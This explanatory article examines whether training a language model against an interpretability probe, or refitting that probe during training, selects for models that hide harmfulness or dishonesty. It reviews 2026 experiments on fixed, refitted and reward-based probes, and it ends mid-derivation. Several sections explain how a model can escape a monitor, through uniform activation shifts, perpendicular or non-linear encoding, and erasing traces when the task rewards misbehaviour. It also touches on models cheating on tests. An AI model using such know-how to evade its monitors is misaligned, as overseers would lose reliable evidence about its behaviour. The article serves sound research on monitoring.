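# Training a Model on a Probe's Signal versus Refitting the Probe: Which Uses Select for Models That Escape Detection

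## Probes, training signals and selection pressure

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Probes add little computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway, and developers have begun to rely on them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's main model family.

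A well-known rule in AI safety forbids training a model on the output of tools like probes, because the model may learn to hide from them. People invoke the rule against very different practices, such as training a model on a probe's signal, which changes the model, and refitting the probe, which changes only the probe. Whether the rule's reasoning carries over from one practice to another depends on whether, how and how strongly the probe's output influences which model results.

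### How a linear probe works

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers called activations. In the four open models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, this list has 3,584 to 5,120 numbers per layer. Training adjusts a different set of numbers, the weights, which stay the same while the model runs. Activations depend on both the text and the weights, so changing the weights usually changes the activations for the same text.

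A linear probe boils the list of activations, h, down to a single number. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and an offset b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a toy model has three activations, h = (1.5, 0.5, 4), and a probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0) and bias b = −1. The weighted sum plus the bias is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.82. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the text. Changing the third activation from 4 to 400 would not change the score, because its weight is zero. The same holds in thousands of dimensions. As Tsatsos notes, the score depends only on the component of the activations along w, so movement in any perpendicular direction does not change it.

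To find w and b, a developer collects texts with known labels (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), runs them through the model, records the activations and uses an optimiser to find the values that best predict the labels. For each example, the optimiser computes the probe's current score p and moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. This moves w towards the activations of harmful examples that score too low and away from those of harmless examples that score too high. The model's weights do not change during this process. Tsatsos fitted probes to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that matches innocent questions in alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?") with dangerous questions in the same words, so vocabulary alone is little help in telling them apart.

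Linear probes began as a way to observe models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers and insisted that the measurement must not affect the model. They suggested using stop_gradient, a command that keeps the probe's errors from changing the model's weights.

### How accurate a probe is

Setting a probe's alarm threshold involves a tradeoff between missed harmful texts and false alarms. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Because harmless traffic usually far outnumbers harmful traffic, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a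 1% false positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on unrelated, benign traffic the heaviest weight when they chose their thresholds.

The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves it unchanged, even as harmful texts fall below a fixed threshold. AUC can also understate a loss at the strict settings that matter in use. When Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested harmfulness probes on updated versions of two open models, the median fall was 0.024 in AUC but 0.10 in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

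All these figures are informative only when measured on texts that were not used to fit the probe. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt, and Kramár and colleagues tested on data chosen to differ from their training data.

Probes can do very well on such tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. They set w to the difference between the mean activations for the two answers, and the probe recognised the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

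Barez and colleagues warn that even a highly accurate probe may have picked up a feature that merely accompanies the property, and that the model may never use the information the probe finds. Tsatsos's probes, for instance, flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in a second test set. If a probe responds partly to how harmful the text sounds, training can lower the probe's score by changing how the text sounds.

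### The rule against training on interpretability

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarized this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

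The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this observation into a prohibition: "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques." In his rule, a model produces an output X by some method M, and an analyst examines M with a technique T. Developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

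If a developer adds a linear probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, the model may learn to evade the probe. Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, to adjust all the weights. The gradient of the score, w·h + b, with respect to the activations h is w. Each update therefore changes the model's weights in whatever way most readily moves the activations of flagged texts backwards along w. This can happen because the model stops planning harm, or because it keeps the same plan and represents it in a direction perpendicular to w.

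Training a model against a deception probe can make the probe's scores useless as evidence. Suppose that before training, 95% of honest answers and 5% of deceptive answers score low on the probe. A low score then multiplies the odds that an answer is honest by 19. If 99% of both honest and deceptive answers score low after training, the multiplier falls to 1. A low score is then no longer evidence of honesty, even though the probe flags fewer answers than before.

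None of this proves that a given training run will produce a model that escapes detection. Yudkowsky allows that part of the pressure goes towards better thoughts, and only experiments can show how large that part is. Mowshowitz expects developers to quickly lose the ability to monitor the model. Other writers have since proposed weaker versions of the rule.

### Selection pressure and drift

Mowshowitz also reads the rule very broadly. He writes mainly about the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and argues that any use of what a monitor finds there applies some of the forbidden pressure if it affects any language model in any way. He quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a stop_gradient box and Toad objects that there is still selection pressure.

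Toad is right that blocking the gradient removes only one source of selection pressure. Mowshowitz's post gives an example from OpenAI. Researchers there noted that if they fix a training environment because a monitor caught the model cheating in it, they fix only the faults the monitor can find. They thought this might push the model very slightly towards undetectable cheating, but had no empirical evidence that it did.

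Once every such influence counts, though, at least four practices end up under the same prohibition:

- updating the model's weights against the probe's score;
- refitting the probe on a new version of the model;
- blocking outputs that the probe flags in deployment;
- letting probe readings guide research, including decisions about which methods or models to pursue.

Selection pressure here means a systematic effect of the detector's readings on which model weights training produces or developers keep. A probe exerts selection pressure if replacing its readings with random numbers, and changing nothing else, would tend to change the weights that training produces or the models that stay in use. This definition concerns only causation, so the pressure can be too weak to matter or can mostly produce better behaviour.

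A probe can also fail through drift, a change in activations that makes the probe less accurate without any selection pressure against it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example of selection. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) against a fixed probe's output lowered the scores of harmful texts until the probe stopped flagging them.

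Duan gives an example of drift. After routine fine-tuning with small add-on modules, the AUC of fixed probes fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of the tested combinations of model, probe, layer and update. The training did not use the probes' signal, so the activations shifted for reasons unrelated to the probes, whose directions stayed the same.

The damage looks much the same in Duan's experiments and in the selection example. In Duan's experiments, a newly fitted probe recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the selection example, the harmful and harmless texts stayed separable, so a new probe could tell them apart again. Refitting therefore shows whether the information is still there, but finding out why the old probe failed requires looking at how the training ran. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes one failure in which the information was lost, so newly fitted probes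 lost accuracy too, and another in which the information remained but continued training moved the activations and took old probes to near chance within 1,500 steps. Activations can also change without doing much harm to a probe. In later versions of Tsatsos's models, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC of the old probes on XSTest changed by less than 0.03.

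### What to ask of each case

Four questions follow from the definition.

- Does the probe's output affect which weights result or survive?
- If so, does it act through a gradient, a reward, the choice of training data or a choice among finished models?
- Do the weights it affects produce the activations that the probe reads?
- Which detector stays held out, so that its reading remains evidence about the model?

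How a probe's signal reaches the model matters because some routes carry far more information than others. At every training step, a gradient through the probe gives a direction of change for each trainable weight that feeds into the activations. A reward gives only one number per output. The policy gradient, the standard method of reinforcement learning, makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, whatever happened inside the model when it wrote them. A detector that filters training data acts less directly still, by changing which texts the model learns from. Using a probe to choose among eight finished models passes on at most three bits (log₂ 8), however precise the probe's readings are.

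Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) is about whether the pressure falls on the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes accepts the rule for straightforward training of language models. He sketches a different design, loosely based on the brain, in which one part of the system holds beliefs and another holds desires. The probe reads the beliefs, but the reward that depends on the probe updates only the desires. Byrnes writes that "the loop doesn't close", so no gradient directly undermines the probe. He soon added a correction that if the system happens on a deception the probe doesn't detect, the reward will still make it repeat that deception more often.

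Ordinary language models have no such division, but a developer can create something like it by freezing every layer up to and including the one the probe reads. Training only the later layers cannot change the probe's score on a given text. The model may still learn to write different text, which the probe will score differently.

Whether a probe is effectively held out depends partly on its angle to the probe used in training. Suppose a developer trains against one probe and keeps a second in reserve, with an angle θ between their directions. If training moves the activations back along the first direction, the sum the second probe computes also falls, in proportion to cos θ. At 25°, it falls about 90% as much as it would for a probe of the same scale along the first direction. A reserve probe fitted to much the same examples may therefore provide little independent evidence.

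## Fine-tuning a model against a probe, fixed or refitted as training runs

The most direct way to train on a probe's signal is to add its score to the loss, so that the gradient runs back through the probe into the model. The developer can keep the probe fixed during the run or refit it as the model changes. In experiments published in 2026, this choice largely determined whether models stopped giving usable harmful answers or kept giving them while the probe stopped flagging them.

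### The loss and its gradient

A loss of this kind has up to three terms:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · s(θ) + β · KL(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. L_task is the ordinary objective, such as predicting the next word of a training text. The second term, s, is the average probe score over the texts in the batch, and λ sets how much it counts. The third is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of an earlier copy of the model.

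Without the KL penalty, a model can lower its probe score by writing incoherent text. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, which describes experiments in training language models to lie detectably, mentions a few early runs without the penalty in which the model very quickly lost the ability to produce coherent text.

For a linear probe with raw score z = w·h + b, the gradient of λz with respect to the activations h is λw. If training could adjust activations directly, one step of size η would replace h with h − ηλw. The toy probe from the previous section had w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, which gave the activations (1.5, 0.5, 4) a raw score of 1.5. With ηλ = 0.1, the step changes the activations to (1.3, 0.6, 4) and lowers the raw score to 1.0, so the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

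Training changes the activations by changing the weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is λJᵀw. A small step changes the activations by about −ηλJJᵀw and the raw score by about −ηλ‖Jᵀw‖². The score therefore falls unless Jᵀw is zero, and the weights that affect it most change most. Harm enters these expressions only through w, so the penalty does not distinguish evasion from improvement.

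The form of the penalty affects how hard it pushes. If s is the probe's probability p, the gradient is multiplied by an extra p(1 − p), which is 0.15 at p = 0.82 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the push is weakest on the texts the probe is surest about. A hinge penalty, max(0, 1 + z), pushes at full strength until the score z falls to −1, a set margin inside the safe side, and then stops.

### A shift that defeats a fixed probe

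Suppose a model has a single activation, h, which is 4 on harmful text and 0 on benign text. The probe's boundary is at 2, so its raw score is h − 2, which is 2 on harmful text and −2 on benign text. The hinge penalty is then 3 on harmful text and 0 on benign text.

Now suppose training moves every text down by 3. Harmful text lands at 1 and scores −1, and benign text lands at −3 and scores −5, so the probe flags nothing and the penalty is zero for both. But harmful and benign text are still 4 apart, and the model may be doing what it did before. A developer who refits the probe will get a new boundary at −1, halfway between the two, which again separates them perfectly.

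The penalty applies only to harmful text, but training also shifts the activations on benign text because the same weights process both. Shifting only the activations on harmful text would require the weights to treat the two kinds of text differently. Shifting both by the same offset does not, so it is an easy solution for training to find.

Adding more fixed probes does not close this gap. To evade k linear probes at once, the model needs to shift its activations by a vector c that lowers each probe's score by enough. If w_i is the direction of probe i and m_i is the required drop in its score, c must satisfy the k equations w_i·c = −m_i. Such a shift always exists if the probes' directions are linearly independent, and with ten probes and a thousand or more activation dimensions there are infinitely many. Whether training finds one has to be tested by experiment.

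### What happens to models trained against a fixed probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers this case in chat models that do not refuse harmful requests. Some of the models never had a refusal mechanism. In others, the researchers had removed it by directional ablation, or "abliteration", which deletes the direction in the activations that goes with refusing. The paper compares three regimes:

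- a fixed probe;
- a warm-retrained probe, which starts each refit from its previous parameters;
- a probe reinitialised at every step, which starts again from scratch.

Models trained against the fixed probe kept their general abilities and still gave mostly harmful answers. Their activations had moved across the probe's fixed boundary, as in the one-dimensional example, but the harmful feature remained linearly readable.

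*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Lena Libon, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, uses the same three regimes and gives detailed numbers. The two papers overlap so much that they are best counted as one line of evidence. Libon and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral 7B Instruct and an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct. At each step the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scored every token of the answers. The loss combined a hinge penalty on those scores with a KL penalty on a separate pool of benign exchanges, and had no task term. A run lasted at most 50 steps, or 800 answers.

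With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT. In StrongREJECT, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable harmful content an answer gives. The activations on harmful and benign answers moved together in the direction −w, and the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary over the first five steps.

The KL penalty did not prevent this and may have contributed to it. Because the activations on benign text shifted too, the penalty pushed the layers after the probe to produce the same outputs from the shifted activations. Layers that learned to compensate for the shift on benign text could also do so on harmful text. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not isolate it.

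Training against the fixed probe had some benefit. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, Mistral's score fell from 0.73 to 0.61 and Llama's from 0.76 to 0.53. This agrees with Yudkowsky's remark that part of the pressure goes towards better thoughts, though here that was the smaller part.

### Held-out probes and ensembles in a toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, asked whether a developer can train a model against some probes and keep others as reliable detectors. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, and had it respond to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or non-toxic. They trained each probe on 500 of these responses, using layer-20 activations averaged over the response.

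In the supervised variant, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments while the loss included the probability from a fixed probe, with λ = 1. The aim was for a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Unlike the loss in the harmfulness experiments, this one had a task term, which rewarded what the probe penalised.

The preference variant used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers, and the ones with the lowest and highest probe scores became the preferred and rejected answers, respectively. Unlike the loss above, this variant passed no gradient through the probe, whose scores only determined the training pairs. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also ran DPO using the text classifier to select the pairs.

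After training, they measured the AUC of the probes used in training, two held-out probes fitted beforehand on other data, and two new probes fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Share of toxic answers | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
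| Supervised, 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, pairs from text classifier | 0.11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The supervised penalty had very little effect. Before training, 22% of the model's answers were toxic. That share rose to 38% after ordinary training and to 35% after training with the probe penalty. The test had 100 prompts, so the difference is three answers, well within what chance could produce.

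Raising λ did not reliably help either. When training alternated among ten probes, values of λ from 1 to 1,000 gave toxicity rates between 32% and 37%. When the program averaged the ten probes' scores, the rate was lowest at λ = 1. A shift like the one in the example would explain this, because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero once the activations are far on the safe side, and even a thousandfold increase in λ may then have little effect.

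When the supervised loss included one probe, that probe's AUC ended 0.032 lower than after ordinary training. AUC was 0.010 lower for the held-out probes and showed no drop for newly fitted ones. This pattern is consistent with training having worked against one direction and left toxicity readable along others. Wehner and Fritz believe that scores fell generally while their order stayed much the same, so lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The AUC figures may therefore understate how badly a probe with its old threshold would have done.

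The held-out probes differed considerably from the training probes. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to separate samples of the same data, and the average cosine between their directions was 0.25, an angle of about 76°. For probes of the same scale, a shift along one probe's direction that lowers its score lowers another's only about a quarter as much, so in this case a held-out probe fitted to similar data remained partly independent of the training probes.

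Training against an ensemble of ten probes rather than one did not reduce toxicity further. It also did not improve the held-out probes in the supervised runs. In the DPO runs, the held-out probes' AUC rose from 0.938 to 0.994, but new probes fitted after training reached an AUC of 0.926 without an ensemble. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can fit new probes.

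Wehner and Fritz's most surprising result is that probes remained more accurate after DPO on probe-chosen pairs than after DPO on classifier-chosen pairs. They suggest that training a model to tell apart answers with high and low probe scores favors keeping the features behind those scores. The evidence for this is thin. After classifier-based DPO, new probes reached an AUC of 0.770, while older held-out probes reached 0.866 on the changed model. The older probes are linear, so at least enough linearly readable information survived to reach 0.866, and the new probes' lower score probably reflects a poor fit. The changed model also wrote toxic answers only 11% of the time, which left few toxic examples for training new probes. Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy and ran each condition with only one random seed.

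The classifier-based run is still valuable as a baseline. Its training didn't use a probe, so any accuracy the probes lost during it was due to drift. Anyone who trains against a probe and then finds it less accurate needs such a run to tell how much of the loss came from selection pressure.

### Why refitting inside the loop is part of training the model

When a developer refits a probe during training, the next gradient passes through the new probe and changes the model's weights differently than the old probe would have. The refit therefore helps determine the final model, whereas a refit after training has ended has no effect on it.

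In the one-dimensional example, if the program refits the probe after the shift, the boundary moves to −1, harmful text at 1 again scores 2, and its penalty returns to 3. Refitting can cancel a uniform shift in any number of dimensions. If every activation vector moves by c, a probe that changes its offset from b to b − w·c gives every text the same score as before.

The whole procedure approximates a min-max problem, in which the model tries to lower a quantity that the probe tries to raise. Let m_H(θ) be the average activations on the model's answers to harmful requests and m_B(θ) those on its answers to benign ones. For a probe whose direction w has length 1, the training problem is:

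min over θ of [ max over w of w·(m_H(θ) − m_B(θ)) + β · KL(θ) ]

The best w points from m_B to m_H, and the inner maximum equals the distance between them. Shifting or rotating both averages together leaves this distance unchanged. To reduce the maximum, the model has to bring the averages closer to each other, which it can do in two ways. It can answer harmful requests harmlessly, so that its answers resemble benign ones. Or it can keep giving harmful answers but represent them the way it represents benign text.

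The actual experiments depart from this formula. Libon and colleagues applied the penalty to the model's own answers, but refitted the probe on harmful and benign answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels, after running those answers through the current model. A fresh probe's AUC on the labelled texts therefore helps to tell the two outcomes apart. It should stay high if the model merely stops writing harmful answers, and fall if the model erases the trace of harm.

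### What refitting did to the models' answers

The table shows Libon and colleagues' results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score on ClearHarm, and utility is the average accuracy on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each trained model, they considered only the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original utility and chose the one that was least harmful on another benchmark.

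| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness | Utility | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | no training | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| | fixed | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| | warm-retrained | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| | reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, abliterated | no training | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| | fixed | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | warm-retrained | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
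| | reinitialised | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Both forms of refitting reduced harmfulness far more than the fixed probe did and lowered utility slightly. The difference between the two forms means little, because differences of a tenth are within measurement noise. When Libon and colleagues rescored the same checkpoints for another test, the warm-retrained Llama scored 0.35 instead of 0.22.

Whether the detector was refitted mattered more than its shape. The paper also reports results for "polytopes", sets of linear probes that classify a text as benign only if every probe does. Some used the activations directly, and others used the output of a small non-linear encoder. The fixed polytopes failed in the same way as the fixed linear probe. When continually updated, a non-linear polytope of 16 probes reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama.

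Models trained against continually updated detectors got low harmfulness scores without learning to decline. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers at the chosen checkpoints. Some answers changed the subject of the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is a very flavourful dish and gave a recipe for garlic shrimp pasta. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a program whose crucial step was a placeholder comment. A large share, especially on Mistral, was broken text. For example, when asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, one model announced a strategy and then counted upwards from 1.

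The penalty marks some activations as bad but supplies no example of a good answer, so the model can satisfy it by leaving the harmful region in any way, including by producing nonsense. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* calls its models "soft-refusing", which fits the training recipe but is too generous for some of the outputs counted as refusals. The damage was mostly limited to harmful prompts. The trained models refused at most 6% of safe requests that merely sounded alarming, compared with 1% to 2% before training.

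The honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gave cleaner results. It trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against continually updated dishonesty probes on 16 layers. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes and to 0.75 with linear polytopes. Answers stayed coherent. When told to prove that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and leaked memos, while a polytope-trained model replied that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

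There is some evidence that this training makes models more resistant to attack than training on outputs does. One simple attack begins the model's answer with a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". Under this attack, the ordinary, safety-trained Llama scored 0.59 for harmfulness, while the abliterated Llama trained with a warm-retrained linear probe scored 0.14. Mistral scored 0.27 after DPO on 5,000 pairs and 0.03 after training with the warm-retrained linear probe. However, the attacks were not adapted to the probe training, and Libon and colleagues warn that such attacks cannot establish that a model is secure.

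Ordinary further training largely undid the new behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned a polytope-trained Llama on 400 benign conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, close to that of an untrained abliterated model. The standard Llama Instruct barely changed with the same fine-tuning, going from 0.11 to 0.12. The paper suggests, but does not test, that probe training may have made only a shallow change to a model whose refusals were gone.

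### Whether anyone can still probe the model

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on using model internals in training, but he worries more about refitted probes than fixed ones. He expects that a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterward. If the developer instead refits the probe regularly during training, say every 100 steps, the training puts pressure on every direction a probe might use, and he thinks the likely result is a model without easily probed representations. He also expected refitting to make the training more effective, so the most effective version would also do the most damage to later audits.

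The 2026 experiments support his expectation about effectiveness, but the damage to audits mostly did not appear. Although the behaviour changed, fresh linear probes separated harmful from benign text about as well after training with refits as before, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 originally (see the table). For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* also reports that a fresh probe works at every layer.

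There are a few signs of the effect Nanda predicted. The AUC figures come from each model's best layer, but when Libon and colleagues looked layer by layer, they found that some later layers had become harder to read in the runs that refitted the probe from scratch. Training against polytopes reduced readability slightly more than training against single probes. On the kind of prompt used in fine-tuning, where the pressure was greatest, the AUC of a fresh probe fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for the polytope-trained Mistral but rose slightly for Llama.

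The refitted probes' directions also rotated by up to about 90° during training. Libon and colleagues interpret this as the probe following a moving representation. Some of the rotation may come from refitting alone, because Wehner and Fritz found that probes fitted to one unchanged model were 76° apart on average.

It is also unclear what a fresh probe detects. In one example, a model trained against an updated linear probe turned a request about a bomb into a dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this to show that the harmful concept remains detectable even in a harmless answer. It also shows how strongly the probe responds to an alarming word. A probe that responds mostly to vocabulary could keep a high AUC on labelled text while the model hid something subtler.

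The test also covers only harmful answers like those in the labelled texts. If the trained model wrote one of these texts in the same context, its activations would be the same as when it reads the text, so the test is fair for answers of that kind. But a trained model that still gave harmful answers might word them differently, and a probe fitted to BeaverTails might do worse on those. The honesty results have a similar gap, because the AUC of 0.99 is for models instructed to deceive. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, fresh probes reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training made the probes only slightly worse there, but they were poor at that task to begin with.

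A model could escape linear probes by encoding information non-linearly. In the one-dimensional picture, it could put half of its harmful text at 2 and half at −2, and leave benign text at 0. The two kinds of text would then have the same average, and no single boundary would separate them, although the square of the activation would separate them perfectly. The high AUC of fresh linear probes indicates that no model hid the information this completely, even when trained against non-linear detectors. If one did, an auditor with only linear probes would see the AUC collapse and might wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

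The runs were also short and the models small by current standards. Fifty steps is half the interval between refits in Nanda's example, although Libon and colleagues refitted after every step. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the only concepts tested were harmfulness and dishonesty. Both are prominent in the training text of any chat model, and a model may need to represent them to understand what people ask of it. A narrower property, such as whether the model is exploiting a flaw in a test, might be easier to erase. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a case in which information was lost and new probes failed as a result.

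The most important condition may be that nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. Nanda points out that training generally follows the path of least resistance, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. For Libon and colleagues' models, giving up harmful answers added almost nothing to the loss, since the KL penalty covered only benign exchanges. A model that earns reward by cheating would lose that reward by stopping, so erasing the trace that the probe detects may be the easier way to lower the probe's score. Wehner and Fritz's supervised runs did reward the penalised behaviour, and toxicity hardly fell, but their probes were fixed. Neither team tried a refitted probe against behaviour that the task rewards.

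## A probe's score as the reward in reinforcement learning

A probe's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The score then helps determine the model's weights, but the policy gradient treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows back through the probe as it does with the losses in the previous section.

The most detailed example comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to make fewer false claims. They used probes mainly because checking facts is expensive. They estimate that web searches for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while computing the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800.

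### Four probes fitted to an outside grader's labels

The probes were trained on another model's judgments of what is true. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted nearly five million checkable claims from them and looked each one up twice on the web. It found 23% of the claims unsupported, about 15 per answer.

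Prasad and colleagues then told Gemma that a grader had flagged one of these unsupported claims, and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini also graded these "interventions". Only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

From these labels and the original Gemma's activations, the team fitted four probes:

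- the localisation probe finds where each claim starts and ends;
- the classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false;
- the correction probe estimates the probability that a correction succeeded;
- the retraction probe does the same for retractions.

These four probes are more complex than the linear probes described so far. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, the same kind of network used in language models. The other three use attention, which learns how much weight to give each token in a passage.

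### How the score becomes a reward

At each training step, the copy of Gemma in training (the student) writes answers to factual questions. The original Gemma reads them, and the first two probes use its activations to pick out claims with at least a 70% estimated probability of being false. The student writes 32 interventions for each selected claim. The original Gemma reads those too, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.

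The paper describes the reward as the product of legibility, substantiveness and the probe's score. The original Gemma, prompted as a judge, decides whether an intervention is readable and whether it names the specific error. Both judgements are yes-or-no, so the probe's score counts only if the intervention passes both.

| Intervention | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
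| Vague, mentions the fact-checking set-up, or takes a different action from the one it declares | 0 |
| Correction that passes the checks | Probe score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, with a cap of 0.65 if the correction fails a stricter test of specificity |
| Retraction that passes the checks | Probe score minus λ, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplied by 0.65 |

The number λ rises when the student retracts more than 40% of the time and falls when it retracts less. When λ is 0.1 and the probe's score is 0.8, the reward is 0.8 for a correction but only about 0.46 for a retraction.

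Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and the student quickly learned to retract. Over the first 60 steps, the share of correctly flagged claims that it successfully retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it successfully corrected fell from 4% to 3%. By the end of training, at step 360, it successfully retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The complete system left about 7.4 uncorrected, a reduction of 58%. This reduction has three parts:

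- The trained model made 10% fewer false claims even without interventions.
- Inserting interventions into an answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 percentage points.
- The interventions fixed or withdrew some of the remaining false claims, which contributed 13 points after subtracting the true claims they wrongly changed.

These figures include best-of-32 sampling, in which the model writes 32 interventions and the reward probes help choose one. The paper's detailed results imply a reduction of about 57% without this sampling. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted interventions, achieved about 31%. Training on the probes' scores therefore added roughly 25 percentage points, and the rest of the reduction came from using probes while the model was writing.

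The student became more accurate while making about as many checkable claims per answer (63.4, compared with 63.6 before training), and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. But it became worse at defending true claims. When the classification probe wrongly flagged a true claim, which happened about once per answer, the untrained model maintained the claim about 37% of the time, while the trained student almost never did. The reward rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, and the reward probes were trained only on interventions on false claims, so the student had no incentive to defend a true one.

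Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If the probes had learned one of Gemini's mistakes, the evaluation would count that mistake as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

### What pressure remains without a gradient through the probe

Let π(x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the output x, and let R(x, θ) be the reward. The reward depends on θ as well as x if the probe reads the activations of the model in training. The expected reward is

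J(θ) = Σ π(x) R(x, θ), summed over all possible outputs.

Both factors can change with the weights, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = E[R ∇log π(x)] + E[∇R].

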